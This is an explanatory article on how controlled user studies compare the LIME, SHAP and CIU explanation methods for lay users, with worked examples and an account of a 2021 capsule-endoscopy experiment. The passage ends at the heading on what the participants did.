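# Comparing LIME, SHAP and CIU as decision support for non-expert users: how controlled studies are designed, run and read

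## What the comparison tests and for whom

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. Many models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs, but the calculation between them involves too many numbers for anyone to read a reason from it. LIME, SHAP and CIU each explain one output of such a model at a time. Researchers use experiments with human participants to test whether these explanations help people.

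In one trial from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021), a person with no medical training looked at a picture of the small bowel, taken by a capsule-sized camera that a patient had swallowed. The person said whether it showed bleeding or normal tissue. Later the person saw the same picture with part of it highlighted and answered again.

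The highlight explained the output of a neural network that the researchers had trained to classify such pictures as bleeding or normal. The network is the black-box model, and its classification of a given picture is the prediction. The highlight is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a method produces it after training to account for a prediction, without changing the model. The person's own answer is the decision. The distinction between prediction and decision matters because Knapič and colleagues showed participants which regions had influenced the prediction but not the prediction itself.

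The three methods pick out those regions in different ways. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near the case being explained. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the prediction among the features, here patches of the picture, using a rule from game theory. LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which show each feature's part in the prediction as a number or a highlight. CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) measures how much a feature could change the output and how favourable its current value is.

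### Three questions about one highlight

Someone who asks whether the highlight "works" could mean at least three things, and papers on explainable AI often run them together.

One question is whether the highlight improves the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people who decide with it and people who decide without it. If people judge 80 of 100 bowel pictures correctly from the picture alone and 86 with the highlight, the value is 6 percentage points. The paper applies this definition to two earlier experiments. In one, where people had to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably raised accuracy. In the other, where they judged the sentiment of texts, the explanations hardly helped because they held little that people could not already get from the text and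 the prediction. Similarly, the bowel highlight can only help a person who would otherwise have missed or misread something.

A study can also test whether the person understands the model better, usually by measuring simulatability, which is how well the person can predict the model's output. Suppose the network tends to mistake dark bubbles for blood in images of the bowel. A person who has grasped this will predict "bleeding" for a picture of dark bubbles, and that counts as a correct answer even though the network is wrong about the patient.

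The last is whether the person likes the explanation, which researchers measure by asking for ratings of satisfaction, trust or preference. These ratings are easy to collect, but they mostly don't track the other two.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran the most direct test of this. They showed people 24 pictures of plates of food with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The explanations showed either similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one online experiment participants predicted the AI's answer, and in another they judged the food themselves with the AI's recommendation in view. People who predicted the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar plates, while those who judged the food preferred and trusted the ingredient lists,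 even though they caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preference and trust differed between the tasks because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim or ignore it.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a different method to separate satisfaction from learning. Its 189 participants, in three groups of 63, chose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations, one received explanations that added no new information, and one received none. All three groups then took a test without help. Participants rated the empty explanations as highly as the useful ones, but those who had received useful ones made smaller errors on the test than those who had received empty ones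 (p = 0.0025). Compared with the group given no explanations, the difference in error fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.073), but the difference in bonus pay for accuracy met it (p = 0.036). The result suggests that satisfaction questionnaires can fail to show whether explanations help people learn. It is not evidence about LIME or SHAP specifically, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

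Predicting an AI's output and describing how it works may be separate kinds of understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines on a chart, with highlights that looked like feature attributions. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' self-ratings correlated with their predictive accuracy only in the group whose highlights were fully correct. This is a problem for studies of LIME, SHAP or CIU on a real network, where nobody knows how correct the highlights are, and so nobody knows whether the self-ratings are informative.

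Ratings still have some value. Buçinca and colleagues grant that preference and trust may predict whether people will attend to an explanation, which they must do for it to help them. Researchers also disagree over how much understanding matters. Baer and colleagues treat it as a step toward satisfaction and well-judged reliance on the model, and therefore worth measuring directly. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, argue that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output in real life, and that the skill is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding well. Who is right depends largely on the user. A doctor diagnosing a patient needs to make better decisions, but a person refused a loan by a bank's model has no such decision to make, and understanding the model may be their only use for an explanation.

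### Who counts as a non-expert

Here, a non-expert or lay user is someone without training in the domain of the decision, regardless of what they know about machine learning. The distinction matters because the literature uses "expert" for both kinds of knowledge. The review *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), which covers 65 user studies, sorts users into AI novices and data experts, so a surgeon might count as a novice. Most participants in the capsule-endoscopy experiment had scientific or technical degrees but no medical background, which makes them lay users here, though hardly typical members of the public. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report domain, AI and data-analysis expertise separately, and suggests that differences in what participants knew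 may explain many contradictory results in the field. It also notes that most studies rely on participants' own estimates of their knowledge, which may be inaccurate.

One reason researchers test explanations on lay people is that the decisions being explained affect some of them. Knapič and colleagues point to the European Union's data-protection regulation, which gives people a right to information about decisions that machines make about them. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue that citizens need to be able to find out whether a model has judged them on a characteristic that is unfair or illegal to use. An explanation fails these people if only a specialist can follow it, and researchers can find that out by testing it on them.

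Other lay participants stand in for experts, such as radiologists and judges, who are hard to recruit because they are few, busy and expensive. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found many papers that had recruited college students in place of the intended users, and several that had recruited only two or three domain experts. Of the 79 user evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, 33 involved non-experts, 29 domain experts and 17 a mixture.

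The lay participants in the bowel trial mainly stand in for health professionals. Knapič and colleagues say they invited lay people because explanations should be simple enough for anyone to understand, but their stated aim is to help health professionals trust the network, and patients do not read their own capsule images.

Results from lay participants standing in for doctors may not carry over to doctors themselves. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) found that non-specialists took explanations as a source of knowledge, while experts compared them with what they already knew and ended up criticising the model. In the bowel pictures, a highlight gives a lay person a hint about where to look. A gastroenterologist already knows where to look, and might gain less from a good highlight but also see at once that a bad one has landed on healthy tissue.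 Whether lay participants gain from the explanations therefore doesn't establish whether doctors would.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed classifying evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is, and most later work has adopted this classification.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score the explanation itself, without human participants. They might measure how closely it matches the model's behaviour or how few features it includes. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated that kind of explanation, or while a method was still immature.

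In human-grounded evaluation, participants, often lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would change the output. This lets researchers draw on a larger pool of participants at lower cost.

Application-grounded evaluation studies people doing their own jobs, such as doctors diagnosing patients. It is the most expensive level of evaluation and the most direct, because it tests the explanation against the system's purpose.

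Most research on explainable AI relies on computed scores and doesn't test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found such tests in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts for particular terms; an earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put it at one in five. Baer and colleagues ran an experiment in which the highlight overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that really determined the AI's answer. Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A method can therefore improve its computed score without any visible benefit to the people who use it, which research that relies on scores alone may miss.

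Studies with lay users are normally human-grounded, and the bowel trial is a fair example. The pictures are real, but the participants are not doctors, and they judge one still at a time, whereas a doctor faces about ten hours of video from a single examination. Buçinca and colleagues, however, count their food experiment as application-grounded when participants make the actual decision, because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition aid. That seems right, since what matters is whether the participants match the intended users.

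By contrast, Amarasinghe and colleagues worked at the application-grounded level. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases with the same options they had in their daily work. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and a third method made the analysts more confident and slower, but the researchers found no improvement in their decisions. The explanations would have looked successful if the researchers had only asked the analysts how they felt.

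### What makes a study controlled

In a controlled study, the researcher decides which explanation each participant sees, includes a condition without the thing being tested, and keeps everything else as equal as possible. The researcher usually assigns participants to conditions at random, with something like a coin toss, so that a participant's condition doesn't depend on who they are.

If a researcher fills the CIU group first and the LIME group last, and the keenest volunteers sign up early, CIU will look good for reasons that have nothing to do with CIU. Random assignment prevents this by spreading patience, eyesight, familiarity with medical pictures and even traits nobody thought to measure evenly across the groups, on average. Some imbalance remains by chance, particularly in small groups. Statistical tests can account for the likely size of that imbalance, but not for bias in how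 people were assigned. Baer and colleagues assigned their participants at random, and in the two groups with the most correct highlights, 51 people each, 16 and 19 had a technical background. Knapič and colleagues write that they "distributed" their participants among three groups, but do not describe a random procedure.

Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they randomised the purchases instead of the people, which gave each condition a comparable mix of easy and hard cases. They did not randomise the order of the conditions. Among the explanation conditions, SHAP came first and random explanations, which were deliberately useless, came last. The analysts were slower with SHAP than with the random explanations. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random ones.

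When the conditions are whole methods, random assignment can show that people who received CIU highlights did better than people who received LIME highlights, but not why. Baer and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of highlighting methods on these grounds. The methods differed in visual appearance, in how much of the picture they marked and in complexity, all at once, so nobody could attribute the result to the correctness of the explanations. A researcher who wants to compare the methods rather than their appearance has to remove those differences before the study begins.

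*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps of such a study in order: state the hypotheses, plan the set-up, choose the statistical tests, run the experiment, and only then analyse the results. With LIME, SHAP and CIU, the set-up takes most of the effort because researchers must generate explanations, choose control conditions, equalise the methods' settings and display, select people and cases, and decide how to measure outcomes.

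## How LIME, SHAP and CIU produce an explanation

LIME, SHAP and CIU all alter the case, run the model again and record how the output changes. None of them requires access to the model's internals, so a researcher can apply them to a neural network as easily as to a simple formula. They differ in which alterations they make and how they turn the outputs into a number for each feature, so they can explain the same prediction quite differently.

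The differences between LIME, SHAP and CIU are easiest to see on a model simple enough to check by hand. Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, plots the function f = 0.3·x₁ + 0.7·x₂, where both features range from 0 to 1. Suppose a bank uses this function to score loan applications, with x₁ standing for savings and x₂ for repayment record, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with the highest possible savings and a poor repayment record, (1, 0.1), scores 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the bank refuses the loan.

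### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly close to any one case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME fits a linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near that case and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

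LIME begins by breaking the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches in a picture. It then makes many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed, and runs the black box on every copy. Copies that still resemble the original get more weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight at exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

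L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and πₓ is the weighting by closeness to the case x. L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, weighted by πₓ, so errors near x count more than errors far away. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of parts in the explanation at K. They first chose K parts with lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, then calculated the coefficients of those parts by ordinary least squares.

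LIME handles tables of numbers differently, because a value such as savings can't be absent in the way a word can. In *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021) tested a version of LIME that draws random values with the same mean and spread as the training data, then weights them by closeness to the case. It also groups the values into ranges, so a bar on one of its charts might refer to any flower with sepals between 5.1 and 5.8 centimetres long, rather than to the exact length of 5.7.

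Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it divides the input into. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal why, since the tone is everywhere in the picture. There may also be no linear model that fits, if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. LIME can measure this fit, so a researcher can check it before relying on the explanation. When Främling and colleagues used LIME to explain the classification of one flower, the fit was below 0.1 for all three possible species, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

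### SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used this rule to build SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

We can illustrate SHAP by revealing the loan applicant's features one at a time and calculating the expected score at each stage. If savings and repayment record both average 0.5 across all applicants, the expected score is 0.5 before any feature is revealed. Revealing savings of 1 raises it to 0.65, a gain of 0.15. Revealing the repayment record of 0.1 then lowers it to 0.37, a loss of 0.28. In the opposite order, the record lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.22 and savings then raise it to 0.37, so the contributions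 are the same.

In most models the order does make a difference, so the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every possible order. For feature i among n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when feature i is also known.

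The formula depends on what it means for a feature to be unknown. Few models accept missing values, so SHAP averages the output over values that the unknown feature might have taken. Lundberg and Lee define this average as a conditional expectation, which weights each value by how likely it is given the known features. In practice, they often simplify by treating the features as independent.

This choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 for people with high incomes and 0 for everyone else, and ignores postcode. Half the population has a high income, and everyone's postcode perfectly matches their income. For a rich applicant, the difference from the average output is 0.5. If SHAP treats the features as independent, income gets all of it. If SHAP uses the conditional expectation, income and postcode get 0.25 each, because postcode predicts the output as well as income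 does. Främling and colleagues used the independent version in their comparison because they wanted to explain the model's behaviour, which in this example does not depend on postcode.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add one number per feature to a baseline, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the baseline and the numbers add up to the prediction. Second, a feature that is missing from the case gets zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number doesn't go down. LIME's explanations also have this additive form, but its weights are a matter of judgement, so the explanations can break the first or third property. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing up a prediction, but it doesn't show whether people want a prediction divided up.

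The calculation quickly becomes too long to do in full. Ten features can be known or unknown in 1,024 combinations, and 50 features in more than a quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME. They showed that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and gives each combination the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

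where s is the number of known features and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. With ten features, a combination of one feature or of nine gets a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a combination of five. LIME, by contrast, favours combinations that keep nearly everything, because those are closest to the original case.

Kernel SHAP saves time by using only a sample of the combinations. According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), it draws them with probabilities that follow these weights, so the sample favors the combinations that matter most. The result is an estimate, and exact values are guaranteed only when every combination is used.

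### CIU

Kary Främling created CIU in the 1990s to explain the recommendations of decision-support systems. *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2019) describes one of the original problems, which was to choose a waste-disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France from more than 3,000 candidates, using 15 criteria. Local residents would want to know why the system had picked their area. Främling took two ideas from decision theory: the importance of a criterion, and the utility of its value, meaning how favourable that value is.

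CIU holds every feature of the case fixed except one, moves that feature through its whole range, and records the lowest and highest outputs, cmin and cmax. It compares them with absmin and absmax, the lowest and highest outputs possible for any case. Contextual importance and contextual utility are then

CI = (cmax − cmin) / (absmax − absmin)

CU = (output − cmin) / (cmax − cmin)

For the loan applicant, moving savings from 0 to 1 while the repayment record stays at 0.1 takes the score from 0.07 to 0.37. Scores can run from 0 to 1, so the CI of savings is 0.3. The actual score of 0.37 is at the top of that range, so the CU is 1. Moving the repayment record from 0 to 1 while savings stay at 1 takes the score from 0.3 to 1, so the CI is 0.7. The actual score is 0.07 above the bottom of that range, so the CU is 0.07/0.7 = 0.1. So savings matter somewhat and are as good as they can be, while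 the repayment record matters a lot and is close to the worst it could be.

CIU's importance and utility values are called "contextual" because both can depend on the rest of the case. In Främling's example, the outdoor temperature matters a great deal to someone's comfort when they are outside and very little when they are indoors.

CIU has to estimate cmin and cmax when it can't try every value. The Python software described in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) tries a feature's lowest and highest values first, then adds random ones, for a default total of 100 samples. If the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, the two extremes give cmin and cmax exactly.

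When nobody specifies a feature's range, the software takes it from the training data, so one applicant with enormous savings could stretch the range and raise the CI of savings for everybody. Changing one feature alone can also create impossible combinations of values, such as an eight-year-old with twenty years of employment, for which the model's output may be meaningless. Främling notes that LIME and Kernel SHAP share this second problem, since they also give the model combinations of values that were not in its training data.

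### Three accounts of one refusal

| Loan applicant scoring 0.37 | Savings = 1 | Repayment record = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, ideal local fit | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value | +0.15 | −0.28 |
| CI | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CU | 1 | 0.1 |
| CI · (CU − 0.5) | +0.15 | −0.28 |

An ideal run of LIME returns the function's slopes, 0.3 and 0.7, for every applicant, because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere. The 0.7 means that a better repayment record would raise the applicant's score, while the Shapley value of −0.28 means that this applicant's present record lowered it compared with the average. Both are correct, but a lay person who saw a long positive bar and a long negative bar for the same feature could easily conclude that the methods disagreed.

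In practice, LIME's results can be far from the ideal. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, ran LIME with default settings on this function for the case (0.7, 0.8) and got 0.040 for savings and 0.331 for the repayment record. Most of the gap is probably due to grouping values into ranges. If the software splits each feature into four equal ranges, it compares savings between 0.5 and 0.75 with savings anywhere else, which gives about 0.05 instead of 0.3. For the repayment record, the same method gives about 0.35 instead of 0.7.

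The last row of the table shows what Främling calls contextual influence, which is importance multiplied by how far the utility lies above or below a reference level, here 0.5. His published figures are often twice as large because he stretches the scale to run from −1 to 1. The results equal the Shapley values in this example because the function is linear and each feature's average is halfway along its range. If the average repayment record were 0.2, the Shapley value for repayment record would shrink to 0.7 · (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.07, but the contextual influence would stay at −0.28 unless the reference level were changed.

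### Importance and influence

Främling's main argument for CIU is that explanations should separate importance from influence. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, illustrates the difference with a student's average grade. A course's importance is the number of credits it carries, and its utility is the student's grade in it. Influence can be determined only against a chosen reference level, such as the class average, by asking which courses pulled the student above or below it.

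The distinction matters most for ordinary cases. An applicant with savings of 0.5 and a repayment record of 0.5 scores 0.5, exactly the average, and both Shapley values are zero. Främling calls this a null explanation. The CIs are still 0.3 and 0.7, so CIU can show the applicant that the repayment record is the one to improve.

Influences can also cancel out. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, explain a model's prediction that an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic had a 63.6% chance of survival. Having no siblings aboard counted strongly in his favour, and having no parents aboard strongly against him. Together, his family circumstances had almost no influence, although different ones could have moved the prediction by about half its full range.

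The zeros correctly show that nothing sets an average applicant apart from the average, so Främling is unfair to call them a failure of SHAP. The mistake is to show them to someone who wants to know what could change. A researcher who compares the methods on lay people needs to decide whether the task requires them to work out what sets an applicant apart or what could change. CIU carries the opposite risk, because a CI of 0.7 describes what would happen if the repayment record went from worst to best, which few applicants could bring about.

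### Contrastive and counterfactual statements

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced this result rather than a named alternative, which may be another class or another case.

In an example from Främling's 2020 paper, a neural network gave a flower a probability of 0.83 of being a virginica iris and 0.16 of being a versicolor. Petal length had a CI of about 0.64 for both species, but its CU was 0.995 for virginica and 0.008 for versicolor. A user who asks "why not versicolor?" can therefore be told that the petal length is almost as untypical of versicolor as it could be, and is highly typical of virginica. With only two classes, as in the bowel pictures, comparing them adds nothing, because the probability of "normal" is 1 minus the probability of "bleeding". Each feature therefore has the same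 CI for both classes, and its CU for one is 1 minus its CU for the other.

To contrast one case with another, CIU can use the other case's utilities as the reference level. Suppose the bank approved a second applicant with savings of 0.4 and a repayment record of 0.8, who scored 0.68. Compared with the second applicant's, the first applicant's savings added 0.3 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 to the score, and the repayment record added 0.7 · (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.49. These add up to −0.31, the whole difference between the scores. In his 2024 paper, Främling compares two houses this way, with predicted prices of $740,222 and $568,000, and finds the basement of the more expensive one about 14% better, though he admits that it isn't obvious what 14% means for a basement.

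Shapley values already contrast the case with the average, but this may not be the comparison the person has in mind. The refused applicant probably cares more about a comparison with someone who was approved.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case for which the model would give a different result. CIU's ranges show which features can change the result on their own. With the repayment record fixed, no level of savings gets the score above 0.37, so savings alone can't turn the refusal into an approval. Changing only the repayment record can raise the score as high as 1. Solving 0.3 + 0.7·x₂ = 0.5 gives x₂ ≈ 0.286, so the bank would have approved the applicant with a repayment record of about 0.286 instead of 0.1.

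CI and CU are enough to rule out savings as a way to raise the score. When the output scale runs from 0 to 1, a feature can add at most CI · (1 − CU) to the score, which is 0 for savings and 0.63 for the repayment record. CI and CU don't give the figure of 0.286. To get that, someone has to know the bank's threshold and use either the formula or a plot of the output against the feature to find where the score crosses it.

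A counterfactual search starts from a desired result and changes the case until the model produces it. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a crude procedure of this kind, which removed the features that contributed most to the predicted class, one at a time, until the prediction changed or it had removed ten. A more careful search could look for the smallest change, or allow only changes that a person could actually make. It might also change two features together, which CIU's single-feature ranges don't cover.

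The search gives the applicant a definite target, while CIU gives an overview of every feature, including those not worth changing. Främling describes CIU's charts as only a partial answer to "what if?", because they don't show which exact changes to make, whether those changes are possible or what they would require. Changing one feature may also alter the CI and CU of the others. Experiments can test whether lay people do better with counterfactuals than with attributions.

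### When either feature is enough

CIU and Shapley values agree in the loan example, but not when features can substitute for each other. Suppose another bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or a steady job, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Half of all applicants have a guarantor, half have a steady job, and the two are independent, so the bank approves three quarters of applicants. One successful applicant has both.

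The Shapley values must add up to 0.25, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75. If SHAP reveals the guarantor first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, and revealing the job then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the job gets the full 0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.125.

CIU, by contrast, gives each feature a CI of 0. Taking away either the guarantor or the job changes nothing, because the applicant still has the other, so cmin and cmax are both 1 for each feature. The CU is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Främling's 2022 paper includes this result in a table for the logical function OR. Read literally, a CI of 0 means that neither qualification matters for this successful applicant, although someone with neither would have been refused.

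LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the altered copies. If it weights the four possible combinations of guarantor and job equally, each feature gets a coefficient of 0.5. As it gives more weight to copies close to the original, the one combination that leads to refusal has less influence, and the coefficients fall towards 0.

Främling replies that CIU can vary features jointly, using the same formulas for a group. When the guarantor and the job change together, the output runs from 0 to 1, so the group has a CI of 1 and a CU of 1. The importance of a group is therefore not the sum of its members' importances, which here would be 0. Patil and Främling make the same point with the Titanic model, though the effect there is small. Ticket price and cabin class had CIs of 0.166 and 0.212 individually, and 0.388 as a group.

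The reply is correct, but someone has to choose the groups. Ten features form 1,013 groups of two or more, which is too many to show anyone. Patil and Främling leave the choice to someone who knows the subject, such as an insurance expert who puts a car's model, age and mileage under "vehicle profile". This makes the explanations readable, but the expert may not group two features that substitute for each other inside the model if they have no obvious connection.

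The Shapley values avoid the zeros, but they can also mislead. A person who reads "guarantor: 0.125" may think losing the guarantor would have made approval slightly less likely, when it would have made no difference.

### From numbers to pictures

Explaining a picture pixel by pixel would produce too many numbers to be useful. Researchers therefore group pixels into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture, and treat each patch as one feature. SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is a widely used algorithm for this. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the picture and describes every pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It assigns pixels to nearby centres of similar colour, moves each centre to the average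 of its pixels, and repeats both steps.

None of the methods can highlight an area smaller than a patch, so if one patch covers both a bleeding spot and the healthy tissue beside it, the highlight will cover both. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) notes that the algorithms that create the patches tend to cut a picture into more pieces than it has objects. This keeps important areas separate but also splits unimportant ones.

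LIME makes copies of the picture with random patches greyed out, runs the network on each copy and fits its linear model to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues then highlight the patches with positive coefficients for a given class. For one photograph, a network's top guesses were an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a Labrador, and LIME produced a separate highlight for each. The highlight for "electric guitar" showed that the network had relied on the fretboard of what was actually an acoustic guitar. A display like this leaves out patches that count against the class.

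Kernel SHAP can use the same greyed-out copies but weights them differently. The replacement colour matters for both methods. Lundberg and Lee describe filling a missing patch with the average of neighbouring pixels instead of grey. In a picture of the bowel, a grey square is unlike anything the network saw in training, while an average of the surroundings might keep some of the red that the replacement was meant to remove.

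CIU fits pictures less naturally, because a patch has no obvious scale from worst to best. The simplest solution is to give each patch two states, visible and blanked out. Suppose blanking a dark patch lowers the network's probability of bleeding from 0.9 to 0.3. The patch then has a CI of 0.6 and a CU of 1. With two states, the CU can only be 1, if the patch supports the class, or 0, if it counts against it, so CIU loses most of the information that separates it from an influence method. Främling insists in a 2022 paper that CIU has no notion of a feature being present or absent, but this isn't true when patches have two states.

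The problem with the guarantor and the job can also occur with pictures. If there are two bleeding spots and either one is enough to make the network confident, blanking just one leaves the output unchanged, so single-patch CIU would highlight neither. LIME and SHAP blank several patches at once and would usually pick up both. CIU would have to vary the patches as a group to do the same. Researchers also have to choose how large the patches are and how the software colours them before showing the highlights to anyone.

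### Stability from run to run

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP use random numbers, so running them twice on the same case can produce two different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME would be fairly robust to this, since it gives little weight to samples far from the case being explained. Främling tested how much the explanations varied in his 2023 paper by using every method to explain one case from each of four models 50 times. He had trained two of the models on formulas of his own. The third predicted survival on the Titanic, and the fourth predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

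Between runs, CIU's results did not vary for the linear formula and varied little for the other models. The Shapley and LIME estimates varied considerably. For the linear formula, even the direction of a bar could change, so a feature could seem to raise the output in one explanation and lower it in another.

Främling created CIU, and parts of the comparison favour it. For the linear formula, he chose a case in which every feature was exactly average, so the true Shapley values are zero and the slightest sampling error can change the sign. The formula also suits CIU, which always tries a feature's two extreme values, and those give the exact answer. He calculated the Shapley values with a general-purpose package called iml rather than with SHAP's own software. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy, so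 it might have varied less.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of the difference than on whether it exists. The estimates also varied for the Titanic passenger, whom Främling had not picked for being average. Other researchers also found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that they thought users should not overlook (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019).

More samples make the estimates steadier but take longer. CIU was also faster. When Främling explained 1,000 cases in each of 50 rounds for the linear formula, CIU took 713 seconds and the Shapley values took 27,786. But a stable explanation can still be a poor one. For the applicant with a guarantor and a steady job, CIU would report an importance of zero for each feature every time.

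In a user study, a researcher can generate each explanation once and show it to every participant, so that variation between runs doesn't add noise to the answers. The result then depends partly on which run the researcher saved. Främling tested only tables of numbers, so his figures don't indicate how much a highlight on a bowel image would move between runs.

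## The 2021 capsule-endoscopy experiment

Knapič and colleagues used LIME, SHAP and CIU to explain the same neural network and tested each method's highlights on a separate group of 20 lay people. They conclude in their abstract that CIU supported people's decisions better than LIME and SHAP did, but their results support this only weakly. None of the three groups decided significantly better with highlights than without. CIU's clearest advantage was in a different task, where people who saw its highlights were better than those who saw LIME's at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones.

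### Pictures, network and highlights

*Red Lesion Endoscopy Dataset* (Cunha, 2018) provides the pictures and masks that mark the red lesions in them. Knapič and colleagues used the larger of its two sets, which has 3,295 non-consecutive video frames. They labelled the 1,131 frames with a lesion "bleeding" and the other 2,164 "normal". A red lesion isn't always bleeding when the camera passes it, so "bleeding" in this experiment means that the frame contains a marked lesion.

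The researchers shrank the pictures from 320 by 320 pixels to 150 by 150 and trained a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, on 2,941 of them. It classified 98.58% of the remaining 354 correctly, making about five mistakes. Labelling every picture normal would have been 63% accurate. The network's outputs were also extreme, with the probability of the wrong class never above 4 × 10⁻²⁴ in the eight examples the researchers list.

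For LIME, the researchers used 2,500 altered copies of each picture and highlighted up to 10 patches. For SHAP, they looked at two versions designed for neural networks before choosing Kernel SHAP, which was slower but gave what they considered the best results. For CIU, they divided each picture into 50 patches and set a threshold of 0.01. LIME and CIU highlights showed the area that supported the network's classification. SHAP highlights showed, for both classes, which patches supported the class in green and which counted against it in red, so the SHAP group had more to interpret.

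The researchers used the masks and a physician's opinion to make sure that the highlights at least partly marked the right areas. Participants therefore saw expert-checked highlights, which a doctor using such a system on new pictures would not have.

CIU took 8.5 seconds per picture, SHAP 9.8 and LIME 11.4. These times are hard to compare because the researchers ran CIU in R on a laptop and the other two in Python on a computing cluster. The difference in setup probably understates CIU's lead, since LIME took about 1 minute 50 seconds per picture when they ran it in R. Speed made no difference to the participants, who saw finished highlights.

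### Participants

The 60 participants, 40 men and 20 women aged 21 to 42, came from a university. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 47 had a master's or a doctorate, and 54 had a background in science or technology. About half (29) had already heard of explainable AI.

The groups differed slightly. The SHAP group had six people with doctorates, compared with three in the LIME group and five in the CIU group, and it included all four participants over 35. Twelve people in the LIME group had heard of explainable AI, compared with eight in the SHAP group and nine in the CIU group.

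### What the participants did

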